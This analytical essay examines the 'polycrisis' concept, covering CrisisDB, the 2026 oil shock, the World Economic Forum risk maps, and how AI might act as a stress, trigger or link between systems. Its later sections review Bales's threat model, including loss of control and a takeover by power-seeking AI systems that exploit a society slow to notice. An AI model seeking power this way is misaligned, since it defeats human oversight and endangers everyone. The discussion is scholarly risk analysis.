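Researchers working with Seshat, a large databank on past societies, have built a collection of historical crises called CrisisDB. Peter Turchin and Daniel Hoyer lead the work, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna.

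Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, used part of this collection to study how preindustrial societies responded to environmental shocks. The study's dataset, *Data from* (Hoyer 2023), lists 13 things that the team recorded as present or absent in each case, including epidemics, uprisings, civil wars, conquest and the assassination of rulers. Where the sources were unclear, the team could mark an entry as inferred or unknown. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues conclude that a society's social structures can help it withstand a major shock and adapt, or can undermine cooperation and lead to violence and collapse.

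A larger study, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), compared what happened once a crisis had begun in 168 cases from prehistory to the post-industrial age. It found that consequences such as wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. The 2024 preprint also considered each society's territory, religion and administration and how recently it existed. The researchers concluded that there is no typical crisis.

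This result counts against a general theory of amplification. If epidemics usually made civil wars more likely, and civil wars usually spread epidemics, the two should appear together more often than they do. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the collection contains only societies in crisis. Suppose that of 100 societies, 16 have both an epidemic and a civil war, 14 have only an epidemic, 14 have only a civil war and 56 have neither. Civil war strikes 53% of the societies with an epidemic and only 20% of those without one, so the two tend to occur together. If the 56 societies with neither are left out, every remaining society without an epidemic has a civil war, compared with 53% of those with one, so epidemics appear to prevent civil wars. CrisisDB doesn't select its cases this crudely, but any collection made up only of crises can hide links between them in the same way.

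CrisisDB also can't show whether crises in different systems now coincide more often around the world. Each case covers one society, and marking events as "present" doesn't show which came first or how severe they were.

Even if today's crises are not new, they could still turn out very badly. In SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, members of the Seshat team say that many of today's troubles have recurred since large societies first formed, which agrees with Ferguson and Kluth. But they also found that the vast majority of more than 150 past crises ended in massive loss of life and the failure of critical institutions.

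### The charge of Malthusian pessimism

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Better farming has so far prevented the worldwide famine that some people expected, so "Malthusian" is now usually an insult. Drezner, in *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, calls part of the polycrisis literature Malthusian and compares it to the fears of the 1970s about population and dwindling resources. He says that much of the rest comes down to climate change, which is real but "not poly-anything", and that the warnings assume feedback effects that may not exist. He calls these effects "negative", meaning harmful, though in systems theory they would be positive feedbacks.

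Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, is more sympathetic than Ferguson and accepts that a more connected world could be vulnerable to a more connected catastrophe. His charge of Malthusianism fits the 2015 paper's expectation of scarcer oil, which fracking upset, but not bank runs or invasions, which can happen without a shortage. His point about climate change is also weak, because the effects of a single cause can still worsen one another. His doubt about the feedbacks is the most serious of the three objections, because only evidence about particular links can answer it.

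His own evidence is that shortages often correct themselves. In 2021 people complained about a lack of container ships and computer chips, but by early 2023 there was a glut of both. Asher Miller of the Post Carbon Institute replies in Resilience's *Is "Polycrisis" the Right Word for Our Times?* (2023) that such fixes can make things worse later. He relies on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that societies respond to each problem by becoming more complex, which helps at first but leaves them less able to cope in the long run.

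Biggs and colleagues give better evidence for this kind of delayed harm. In the western United States and south-eastern Australia, firefighters put out small wildfires for years, and the unburnt wood then fed much larger ones. Engineers have straightened and walled in rivers, which left the land less able to absorb floods and made severe floods more frequent. These examples show that a fix can make later crises worse, but not that it usually does. It is hard to see, for example, how a glut of computer chips would make the next chip shortage worse.

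### When one crisis eases another

Noah Smith, an American economist and blogger, goes further than Drezner and argues that crises often help to solve one another. Smith (2023) wrote *Bank weakness is how our economy cools off* soon after two sizeable American banks failed during a period of high inflation. He expected the banks' weakness to reduce inflation, because in a stable economy one problem tends to make another easier to solve.

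Worried banks lend less, so people and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. The banking crisis therefore eased inflation. But inflation had worsened the banking crisis, because the US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation. Higher rates cut the value of bonds the banks owned, which was a large part of why they failed. Together the two links form a negative feedback loop, even though one of them amplifies harm. American inflation fell over the following months, but it had been falling since the previous summer, so the banks' troubles can explain only part of the drop.

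The 2008 food crisis shows why an analyst's choice of measure matters. Between 2004 and 2008, the price of rice rose by 255% and that of wheat by 81%. Export restrictions contributed greatly to the rise in rice prices, one of the better-documented cases of amplification. The financial crisis then pulled food prices down, just as the recession lowered oil prices and larger harvests lowered grain prices. Judged by price alone, the financial crisis dampened the food crisis.

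The financial crisis eased the food price crisis but probably made hunger worse for many people. Biggs and colleagues point out that cereals in January 2009 still cost 50% more than in 2005. Meanwhile, the financial crisis had reduced exports, jobs and government support for the poor in many low- and middle-income countries. They cite simulations suggesting that an additional 457 million people were at risk of hunger. Cheaper grain did much less for families who had lost their income than for those who still had one.

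Tooze complains that Drezner and Smith look for a negative feedback loop whenever they see a shock. He would rather start from John Maynard Keynes, who argued that an economy can get stuck with high unemployment unless somebody acts. Yet Tooze agrees that societies have contained many crises. In his 2022 essay he wrote that the world had "dodged several great depressions", developed vaccines and avoided nuclear war, and that innovation might also help with the environment.

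Their main disagreement is about whether the easing happens by itself. High prices encourage farmers to plant more without government instruction, but rescuing a bank takes ministers, money and some knowledge of what worked last time. Biggs and colleagues credit memories of the Great Depression for governments' coordinated response in 2008. Deliberate dampening of this kind uses up coping capacity, so it may fail when several crises demand it at once. Automatic dampening is less likely to run out, but it can be slow and does little for people who can't pay.

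Some crises also do not spread. The historian Harold James (2024) observed that, with wars in Gaza and Ukraine and deep political divisions in rich countries, crises were everywhere "except in the economic data". The world economy was growing and stock markets were booming. James thinks such moments tend to produce innovations that leave people richer and safer. That may be true on average over centuries, but the outcomes in CrisisDB suggest that people living through a crisis cannot count on it.

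### The oil shock of 2026

The United States and Israel's recent war with Iran tested several of these ideas. At the start of 2026, many forecasters expected oil to cost around $50 a barrel because stocks looked large and demand was flat. The war then interrupted oil shipments. By April, Brent crude, the main international benchmark, had passed $100, and some analysts predicted $150, according to The Jakarta Post's *The coming inflation deflation whipsaw* (2026).

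The model of synchronous failure fits the start of this shock poorly. Oil stocks were large and demand was flat, so the market had plenty of slack and no slow build-up of stress. A large enough trigger doubled the expected price anyway. Homer-Dixon could reply that dependence on a few shipping routes had built up over decades and was a hidden weakness. That is reasonable, but a weakness so constant can't explain why the shock happened when it did.

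The disruption did spread beyond crude oil to other commodities. Phenomenal World's *The Polycrisis*, the newsletter that covered the scramble for gas in 2022, called the war "the mother of all commodity-supply shocks". In April, The Jakarta Post described general inflation caused by expensive commodities as still only a threat. No banking collapse like that of 2008 followed in the first months of the war. These effects all spread outwards from the war. For a polycrisis, the resulting crises would also have to affect one another, for example if unrest over fuel prices stopped a government from securing new supplies.

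There was also some dampening. Phenomenal World reports that the shock is speeding up the move away from fossil fuels. Some critics of the polycrisis idea call a response to one crisis that also helps with another a "polysolution". This would be a good example, since a country that buys electric buses to escape expensive oil also cuts its emissions. But the help arrives over years, after fuel bills have already risen.

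The Jakarta Post says AI may lower the prices of many goods and services in the longer term. This could partly offset the upward pressure on prices in the inflation figures and still leave some people worse off. A driver who can't afford petrol gains little from cheaper software, and someone who loses a job to AI still has to pay for heating.

### What the World Economic Forum's maps measure

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published each January, includes the most widely seen picture of how global risks connect, a map in which lines join risks such as inflation, war and extreme weather.

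The lines on the map come from a survey in which the Forum asks experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere which other risks each risk is likely to set off. It draws stronger lines where more of them agree. The map therefore measures what well-informed people believe about causes. Those beliefs may be sound, but the experts read the same news, so a year of headlines about polycrisis could strengthen the lines even if nothing in the world had changed. A line may also join two risks that only share a cause. Because the Forum asks only what a risk might set off, the map cannot show the links Smith describes, in which one crisis eases another.

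In the 2026 edition, the experts ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th for severity over the next two years, near the bottom of the list, but fifth over the next ten. The low short-term rank partly reflects how the Forum categorizes risks. It lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, and they ranked second and sixth over the same two years, though AI can worsen both. If AI does harm mostly by worsening other risks, ranking it separately will understate its importance.

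Researchers could still use the maps for testing, by taking the links from an old edition and checking whether the connected risks later became crises together more often than unconnected ones, after allowing for chance. The same test on CrisisDB would need dates for each event and a comparison group of societies in quieter times. So far, the firmest evidence of amplification comes from single episodes such as the rice export bans, where the chain of causes is short and each step is visible in prices.

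## Is AI a stress, a trigger or a link between systems?

Polycrisis writers who classify AI mostly call it a stress. It can also be a trigger, or a link that spreads problems from one system to another. Calling it a stress reflects how many systems it affects. But AI is changing much faster than the other stresses in the model, and some of the outcomes people fear most from it would not count as crises.

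### How polycrisis writers place AI

The paper that lists six kinds of link between crises mentions AI in a single sentence. It describes AI as a revolution in the information system, with unclear effects on jobs, decisions and security. The information system is one of five global systems that the paper describes as changing radically at the same time.

AI has since become more prominent in the Cascade Institute's work. In a preliminary list of 12 stresses, the institute included the spread of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but called its effects "still nascent". Those effects included lost jobs, misaligned AI, accidents in automated systems, cyberattacks and surveillance. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, a report for the financial industry, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) broaden the entry to "Propagation of artificial intelligence" and no longer call its effects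 nascent. In their list of 14 stresses, it affects six of the nine global systems they consider, as many as climate heating does.

Their general explanation is that companies and governments are developing and deploying AI faster than anyone can govern it. They place its origin in infrastructure, where AI is opaque, poorly regulated and increasingly autonomous, and trace its effects from there:

| System | How AI weakens it, according to Lawrence and colleagues |
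|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Automated hospitals, energy systems and supply chains have new weak points, and cyberattacks become a bigger threat |
| Economy | Machines displace workers, inequality grows, and finance may become more opaque and interconnected |
| World order | An arms race discourages caution, states compete for chips and minerals, and criminals and terrorists can do more damage |
| Social order and governance | Misinformation reduces trust, and governments can use AI for mass surveillance |
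| Energy | Data centres' demand for energy may rise 160% by 2030 |
| Food | Data centres need cooling water that farms also need |

These effects are very unequal. Competition for water can hurt farmers near a data centre, but it seems unlikely to weaken the world's food supply as much as mass unemployment would weaken the economy. The list of six systems also leaves out climate and health, even though Lawrence and colleagues say in the same profile that data centres' carbon emissions may more than double, and mention terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They acknowledge that the count measures how widely a stress reaches, not how severe it is.

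The indicators that Lawrence and colleagues suggest for tracking AI are weaker than the profile. Most are databases of incidents, such as the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards and the CyberPeace Institute's record of cyberattacks. Another is the AI Safety Index, which grades seven leading AI companies. But Lawrence and colleagues criticise other risk reports for mixing events with long-term processes, and incidents are events. By their own definition, a stress should show up as slower and more expensive recovery from shocks. The number of AI incidents could rise just because more people use AI, even if hospitals recovered from cyberattacks as quickly as ever. A better indicator would be how many days hospitals take to restore their records after an attack, and whether recovery is getting slower at the most automated hospitals.

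Other polycrisis writers focus more on AI investment. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, the first interview in a podcast season he made with Kate Mackenzie, says that AI is "not the investment boom we wanted, but it's the one we got". Their series covers AI's effects on geopolitics, climate, weapons and economic development. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of American output a year. In November, Tooze (2026), in *Top Links 1273 AI price shock*, wrote that building this infrastructure was causing serious inflationary pressure in the United States.

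The Cascade profile says little about this investment. The omission matters because the investment creates a stress that partly opposes the others. AI displaces the most workers if it succeeds, whereas the investment is most likely to end in a crash if AI disappoints. Job losses and a crash could still coincide, since investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on railways. But "AI" covers several stresses, which need not all worsen together.

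### Drought and lightning at once

AI could easily cause the sudden, unpredictable events that serve as triggers. A faulty update could shut down a payment system, for example, or a convincing fake video could start a bank run.

AI may also weaken the systems that such events strike, which would multiply the effect of making the events more frequent. Suppose a power grid faces ten serious cyberattacks a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a crisis. The chance of at least one crisis in a year is 9.6%. If AI doubles the number of attacks, or makes the grid so hard to supervise that each attack is twice as likely to cause a crisis, the yearly chance rises to about 18%. If it does both, the chance rises to 33%. Together, the two changes add nearly 24 percentage points, while their separate effects add up to about 17.

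An attacker can also choose when to act, as an arsonist can wait for a drought. A criminal group using AI to search for weak points would tend to strike systems that were already close to overload, so treating the trigger as random would underestimate the danger.

Whether AI is a stress, a trigger or a link between systems affects what governments should do. Lawrence and colleagues warn leaders against fixating on triggers, because some trigger will almost inevitably come along as long as the stresses keep worsening. That is good advice for triggers nobody can stop, such as lightning, but it is less persuasive when people can control the source of the triggers. If a company restricts access to a model that helps users attack power grids, it reduces the number of triggers, and that may be worth doing.

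AI can be both a stress and a trigger. So can climate heating, which weakens farming over decades and also produces the heatwave that ruins a particular harvest. This is consistent with the Cascade framework, which allows a stress to produce a trigger, but it makes it hard to divide responsibility between the two. An analyst can separate the causes of a wildfire because the drought would still be there without the lightning. If she imagines a crisis without AI, she may remove both the weakness and the event that exploited it, so she can't tell how much each contributed. She would do better to ask about specific effects, such as whether the same attack would have failed against a less automated grid.

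### Alike or connected

AI might also be a link between systems in two different senses. Systems can become alike because they use the same technology, or connected so that a failure in one passes to another.

Suppose a hospital and a bank use the same flawed AI model. A single malicious instruction could disable both. The flaw is a shared weakness and the instruction is a shared trigger, but the hospital's failure does not affect the bank. Lawrence and colleagues call this kind of similarity homogenization and list it as one of five generic stresses that can weaken any complex system.

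A real link would exist if a power company used AI to balance its grid and the AI ran in a data centre powered by the same grid. A power failure could then shut down the AI, which could make the power failure worse. This is close to the model of coupled power and computer networks, where each network needs the other. How much this matters depends on whether the data centre has backup generators and whether engineers can still balance the grid by hand.

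A connection can also give someone power over the people who depend on it. Sahay's guest Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has studied how states use central points in global networks to coerce others, as the United States has done with the SWIFT system for bank messages. A government that controlled the main AI providers might be able to do the same by threatening to cut off access, and the harm that spread through the link would then be deliberate.

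In Sahay's interview, Farrell considers two futures for the industry. A few companies might supply AI much as utilities supply electricity, or many models might circulate with public weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can run and modify a model if they have its weights, and such models would be hard to regulate. In the Cascade Institute's terms, the first future worsens concentration, another of the generic stresses, because a shock to one provider could disable everyone who depends on it. The second worsens the dispersion of power, because small groups could do more damage. Measures against one of these stresses may worsen the other. Lawrence and colleagues recommend more diverse and distributed connections as protection against concentration, but with AI this could give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

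AI can be a stress, a trigger or a link between systems, depending on which of its effects is in question. A map of a possible polycrisis would be more useful with separate boxes for, say, job losses, cyberattacks and dependence on a particular provider than with one box labelled "AI", because these problems have different consequences.

### A stress that grows tenfold in a year

Stresses are supposed to build over years or decades, but in January METR (2026) estimated that the time horizons of AI models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Even at its previous estimate of 109 days, time horizons would increase tenfold in a year.

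METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised. The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

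Estimates of the growth rate have proved more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while one plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more: METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 when it enlarged its set of tasks. Either way, the doubling time is a few months, whereas a drought or an ageing population can take decades.

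A stronger objection is that the tests don't represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a gap of 33 times stayed constant, real work would be only about five doublings, or 15 to 18 months, behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and AI will look more like an ordinary stress. Farrell also doubts that AI will transform society quickly, because earlier industrial revolutions took decades.

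Even the fast figures don't strictly rule out AI as a stress, because the definition concerns how long a process lasts, and AI has been spreading for years. But the model also relies on stresses being slow enough to give warning. Lawrence and colleagues recommend watching stresses instead of triggers because people can track and model them, and so see a crisis becoming more likely in time to act.

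Fast growth undermines this. Suppose the strain AI puts on a government agency starts at 1% of the agency's capacity to cope, and grows tenfold each year while that capacity grows by 20%. The strain reaches 8% of capacity after one year and 69% after two, and the agency is overloaded about two months later. If the strain were instead growing by 3% a year and capacity were fixed, going from 69% to overload would take 12 years. An annual report would give plenty of warning of the slow stress but very little of the fast one.

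This example assumes that strain grows in proportion to time horizons, and nobody has shown that it does. Doubling the length of task that AI can complete doesn't double the number of people who lose their jobs, because many organisations adopt new tools slowly and some never let AI do tasks it is capable of. The lag may be shorter for cyberattacks, because attackers don't need their victims' permission to use AI.

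AI progress is also hard to forecast, as one of the profile's figures shows. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts collectively gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey the year before had put the date at 2060. When forecasts can shift this much in a year, AI is hard to track as a stress in the way the model requires.

AI may also speed up its own growth. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluators saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Other stresses can also accelerate themselves, as when warming thaws frozen ground and releases more greenhouse gas. An analyst who projects such a stress at its current rate will tend to predict the overload later than it occurs.

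The stress-trigger-crisis model was built from past crises, which may be a weakness when its subject is new. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people reach for historical analogies in uncertain times and usually find comfort in them, as with the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. He rejects the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project and calls for more radically new thinking. But he doesn't offer a better model, and with the Cascade framework, researchers at least know what to measure. His warning applies most directly to the framework's time scales, which come from droughts, debts and oilfields.

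### Harms that settle in

The Cascade Institute counts only sudden, unstable harm as a crisis, so its definition leaves out some of the worst possible effects of AI, which would be gradual or lasting.

A ruler could use AI to monitor everyone and replace his soldiers and officials with loyal machines. Seizing power might cause a crisis, with street fighting and the courts shut down. That crisis would end once his hold was secure, but for most people the worst might still be to come. A famine that kills a million people in one year is a crisis, but a regime whose policies kill 100,000 people a year for fifty years may never count as one, even though it kills five million people in total.

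Defining a stress as something that weakens a system has a similar problem. Lawrence and colleagues list mass surveillance among the ways AI puts stress on social order, and it can weaken a democracy. But once a dictator is in power, the same cameras and software help him detect plots and survive protests. They make his regime more resilient, so they are now a source of stability rather than a stress.

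Gradual harms can also fall outside the definition. The profile mentions that AI could threaten humanity's existence through cumulative processes as well as an abrupt catastrophe. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take back control, without large numbers of them suffering in any single month. Job losses could also be severe but spread over twenty years. Lawrence and colleagues cite an International Labour Organization estimate that one in four people work in occupations exposed to displacement. Whether displacement became a crisis would depend heavily on how quickly the jobs disappeared.

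Defenders of the framework can fairly reply that a theory of sudden breakdown doesn't have to cover every kind of harm. But the omission becomes dangerous when governments judge their success by the number or severity of crises. Emergency powers and AI surveillance might quickly end a wave of unrest but leave behind a government that nobody can remove, which would look like success if only crises were measured. Analysts could avoid this mistake by also assessing the condition the system settles into, including how many people it harms each year and how hard it would be to leave.

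### Five systems and one common stress

A stress common to several systems can greatly affect how often their crises coincide. Suppose that five systems, such as finance, food, energy, health and government, each have a 10% chance of being in crisis in any given year. If the chances are independent, three or more systems will be in crisis together in about 0.9% of years, or roughly once in 117 years.

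Now suppose that AI advances unusually fast in one year out of five. Each system's chance of a crisis is 40% in a fast year and 2.5% in other years, so the average is still 10% (a fifth of 40% plus four fifths of 2.5%). Within a year, a crisis in one system has no effect on the others. Yet three or more systems are in crisis together in about 6.4% of years, or roughly once in 16 years.

| | Independent systems | Systems with a common AI stress |
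|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a crisis in each system | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of crises a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years with three or more systems in crisis | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Chance that a second system is in crisis when the first is | 10% | 32.5% |

The sevenfold increase comes entirely from timing, so a common stress alone doesn't meet the Cascade Institute's definition of a polycrisis, which requires the crises to interact. Lawrence and colleagues go too far when they call their 14 stresses the underlying causes of global polycrisis, at least if they mean that the stresses are enough to produce one. When AI stresses two systems, something else still has to connect them to each other, such as a physical link or a limited number of people who have to deal with both crises.

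The result also depends on AI harming all five systems in the same years. Suppose the main danger to finance is a crash when AI disappoints, so that finance is never in crisis in fast years and has a 12.5% chance of a crisis in the others. Its average chance is still 10%, and the other four systems behave as before. Three or more systems are then in crisis together in 3.6% of years. That is four times the figure for independent systems, but only a little over half the figure when AI affects all five alike.

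The bottom row of the table shows how easily a common stress could be mistaken for amplification. Someone with only a list of past crises would see that a crisis in one system was more than three times as likely when another was in crisis, and might conclude that crises were spreading. Looking at fast years and slow years separately would test that conclusion. In a fast year, a second system has a 40% chance of being in crisis whether or not the first one is.

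## How could harms from AI make one another worse?

For AI to cause a polycrisis, and not just crises that coincide, harm must spread from one crisis to another. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this would happen mainly when one harm from AI uses up or damages society's capacity to respond, making the others harder to deal with. This mechanism is plausible and would count as amplification. Bales has much less support for his further claim that the result could be a permanent catastrophe.

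### What Bales assumes

A threat model is a systematic assessment of particular ways something could go badly wrong. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares his to how NASA thinks about a space mission. Engineers look for failures that are plausible enough to guard against, without first proving that any will happen. Bales is concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

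He makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many people, companies and governments share power, so nobody can act with impunity against the united opposition of everyone else.
- AI speeds up social and technical change, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none is so insatiable that it would conquer the world in pursuit of some trivial goal.

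Bales also assumes that AI will soon equal or surpass people at many tasks and become central to the economy, the armed forces and research. Together, these assumptions exclude the familiar scenario in which one superhuman system appears and quickly takes over. He asks whether things could go just as badly without such a takeover. His assumptions describe only the starting point, so power that is divided at first could still end up in very few hands.

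### Seven kinds of harm

The argument has three steps. First, AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, which Bales calls harm factors. Second, these will interact, making the total harm much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, this total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He discusses seven harm factors. Four involve people misusing AI, through cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. The fifth is accidents, such as a faulty system shutting down a hospital. The last two are lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Both can result from many people's separate decisions, even if nobody misuses AI.

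This is the best-supported step. For cyberattacks, Bales cites tests of language models' hacking skills and uses the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, as a guide to the possible costs. He also reports contrary evidence that disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results by early 2025 and that automation can create jobs as well as destroy them. But his argument doesn't need all seven harms to happen.

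One worry is that anyone can create more harm factors by dividing the same harm more finely. Bales gives the example of counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's, and answers that the division only has to be natural and useful. That is reasonable, but the second step compares a total with a sum of parts, so the result also depends on which harm is assigned to which part. If inequality leads to riots, an analyst could count the riots as part of the harm from inequality or as the product of an interaction. Bales says analysts must avoid counting the same harm twice but doesn't explain how.

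He also uses "polycrisis" more loosely than the Cascade Institute does. His harm factors needn't be sudden, so they can include a long decline in wages.

### Four ways to lose the capacity to respond

Bales briefly mentions two direct links between harms. Cyberattacks could make it harder to keep weapon designs secret, and people alienated by inequality might be easier to mislead. Seven harm factors make 42 such pairs, counting each direction separately. Bales identifies four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to cope with all the others, rather than arguing for each pair.

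AI could break the social contract. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, one of the researchers behind CrisisDB, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In their accounts, rising inequality makes more people want to join the elite, both to avoid falling behind and to share its power. Many of them fail. Some then try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from a public that inequality has also alienated, and the conflict weakens the state. This is a serious theory with historical evidence behind it, but it explains why unrest starts better than where it leads. The consequences of past crises in CrisisDB were largely unpredictable.

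AI could also exhaust society's capacity to deal with problems, because the money and effort that companies, governments and charities put into its harms would not be available for anything else. Bales points to Covid, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little room for other patients. He also cites research on disaster fatigue, in which people who have lived through repeated disasters become defeatist and stop using the resources they still have.

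The hospital example is the strongest evidence he gives for any of the four mechanisms, but it covers a narrow kind of capacity. Two harms exhaust a shared capacity only if they need the same people, money or equipment, and a wave of fake videos doesn't take up the hospital beds that an outbreak fills. For very different harms, the most likely shared resource is the attention of a few senior officials.

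Rich and powerful people might fail to act because the harms don't reach them. They can pay for a private hospital when an accident closes the public one, or live in a gated community when violence breaks out. Bales cites Jared Diamond, who argued in a 2005 book that such insulation contributed to the collapse of some past societies. Insulation would probably weaken the response to unemployment more than the response to biological weapons, because a gated community offers little protection from an engineered virus. This mechanism also conflicts with the one about the social contract, because an elite that fears a coup has a strong reason to act, although it may choose repression over reform.

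Finally, AI could degrade the information that people rely on. Disinformation would lead some people to believe false things and others to distrust true ones, while rapid change would make it hard for anyone to stay well informed. People would then struggle to agree on what the problems are. Bales cites no study for this step in his argument. His remark about elections suggests that disinformation had not yet done damage on this scale when he wrote, though trust could decline without changing who wins elections.

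### Why a small loss of capacity can matter

Bales doesn't estimate how large these effects might be, but a simple example shows why they could be large. Suppose a government team can resolve ten security incidents a week. It receives four AI-enabled cyberattacks a week and, from an unrelated source, four alerts about biological weapons. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, incidents arrive at random and some take longer to resolve than others. If *a* incidents arrive each week and the team can resolve *c*, the average number unresolved at any moment is:

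a / (c − a)

| Incidents each week | Incidents the team can resolve each week | Average number unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cyberattacks | 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 weapons alerts | 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 of each | 10 | 4 |
| 4 of each | 9 | 8 |

If each problem occurred alone, the team's average backlogs would add up to 1.33 unresolved incidents. When both occur together, the average backlog is 4, three times as many, even though the team can still resolve incidents faster than they arrive. The cyberattacks make the weapons problem worse, since preventing them would reduce the average number of unresolved weapons alerts from 2 to 0.67.

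In the last row, the team loses a tenth of its capacity, perhaps because officials no longer trust one another's information, and the backlog doubles. If the team had faced cyberattacks alone, the same loss would have raised the backlog by only a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.8.

Exhaustion increases *a*, the number of demands, while the other three mechanisms mostly reduce *c*, the ability to meet them. This difference affects how long the damage lasts. A team can clear its backlog once the attacks stop, but a country may need decades to rebuild trust or a functioning state.

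The two problems interact only because they share a team. Splitting the team would stop them from affecting each other, but it would make both worse. Two teams that could each resolve five incidents a week would have an average of four unresolved incidents each, or eight in total. Governments should therefore try to reduce total harm, which sometimes means accepting more interaction.

### Three routes to catastrophe

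Coping badly is far less serious for a society than losing its future. Bales describes three ways the first could lead to the second, and calls all of them speculative.

One possible outcome is extreme concentration of power. AI's benefits might go mainly to a few people, companies or countries, while automated armies and surveillance could give rulers more control than any past dictator had. Disinformation and weak institutions would make it harder to prevent this, for instance by breaking up monopolies. Bales says the closest historical precedents suggest widespread suffering. Even without that suffering, he thinks such a world would probably miss out on a much better future.

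This route seems to need a weak state at the start and an extremely strong one at the end. Bales replies in a footnote that AI could weaken some states while strengthening others, or that disorder could allow a coup that produces a powerful dictatorship. In the second case, a count of crises would include the disorder but might leave out the dictatorship, which would be worse.

Another route is systemic loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems until those systems shape society and nobody directs the whole. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because AI would do more and more tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, and organisations that refused to use it would lose to those that did. Bales gives two reasons to expect bad results. Many systems would serve narrow groups, and their competition could waste resources or even lead to wars. They might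 also pursue easily measured targets, such as national income, at the expense of the wellbeing those targets are supposed to track.

Bales admits that the world already looks somewhat like this. He thinks AI would make it worse partly because a society that no longer depends on human effort may give less weight to human preferences, an argument he takes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). That paper traces the general worry to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's potential or its core values.

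The last route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves. Sceptics doubt that any AI will be both ambitious enough to try this and capable enough to succeed. Bales argues that during a polycrisis an AI would need less ambition and less capability. If a few powerful people had already put AI in charge of armies and companies, it would start with much of the power it needed. An attempt would also be less risky, so even a moderately ambitious system might make one, and a divided, overstretched society would be slower to notice. He compares this to the view that Spain conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in the south was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture more of it.

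Interaction between harms matters most in the takeover route, because the polycrisis could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. It matters less for concentration of power, which unequal access to AI might bring about even if nobody launched a cyberattack or spread disinformation. Bales says that loss of control could also happen without a polycrisis, though he thinks a polycrisis would make it more likely. His third step formally requires only that the total harm be large enough, whether or not interaction makes the difference. Someone could therefore accept that step and still think that the polycrisis contributed little to the harm.

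The most direct route, which appears only in a footnote, is that a society weakened by AI would be more vulnerable to an ordinary pandemic or a nuclear war. This doesn't require a new kind of dictatorship or an AI that seeks power, and the Covid example supports it better than it supports any of the other three routes.

### How much does plausibility prove?

Bales deliberately sets aside both AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, and interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, which could prevent other harms. He leaves these out because he is interested in scenarios where things go very badly, and he expects the harmful effects to dominate there.

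That is a sensible way to search for dangers, but it causes a problem for the second step. Bales says that because nobody can see the future, he will assess that step by expected harm, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their chances. This average has to include outcomes in which harms ease one another. If he considers only the worst scenarios, we should expect harms to make one another worse in them. His argument shows that AI harms could amplify one another, but not that they would do so on average.

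This objection does not defeat his stated aim, which is only to show that the threat deserves more study. But each step of his argument is uncertain, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 2.7% chance. At 10% for each step, the figure is 0.1%. Both figures should be lower for anyone who doubts his assumptions about the future.

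Even a 0.1% risk deserves some attention when the harm is permanent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set a similar threshold for their grand challenges. But many other threats also meet a threshold this low, so governments can't use it to decide how much to spend on this one. Bales accepts that he hasn't shown the risk is large enough to call for action. If it is, he suggests giving priority to preventing the concentration of power, which plays a part in all three of his routes.

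### If people can't keep up

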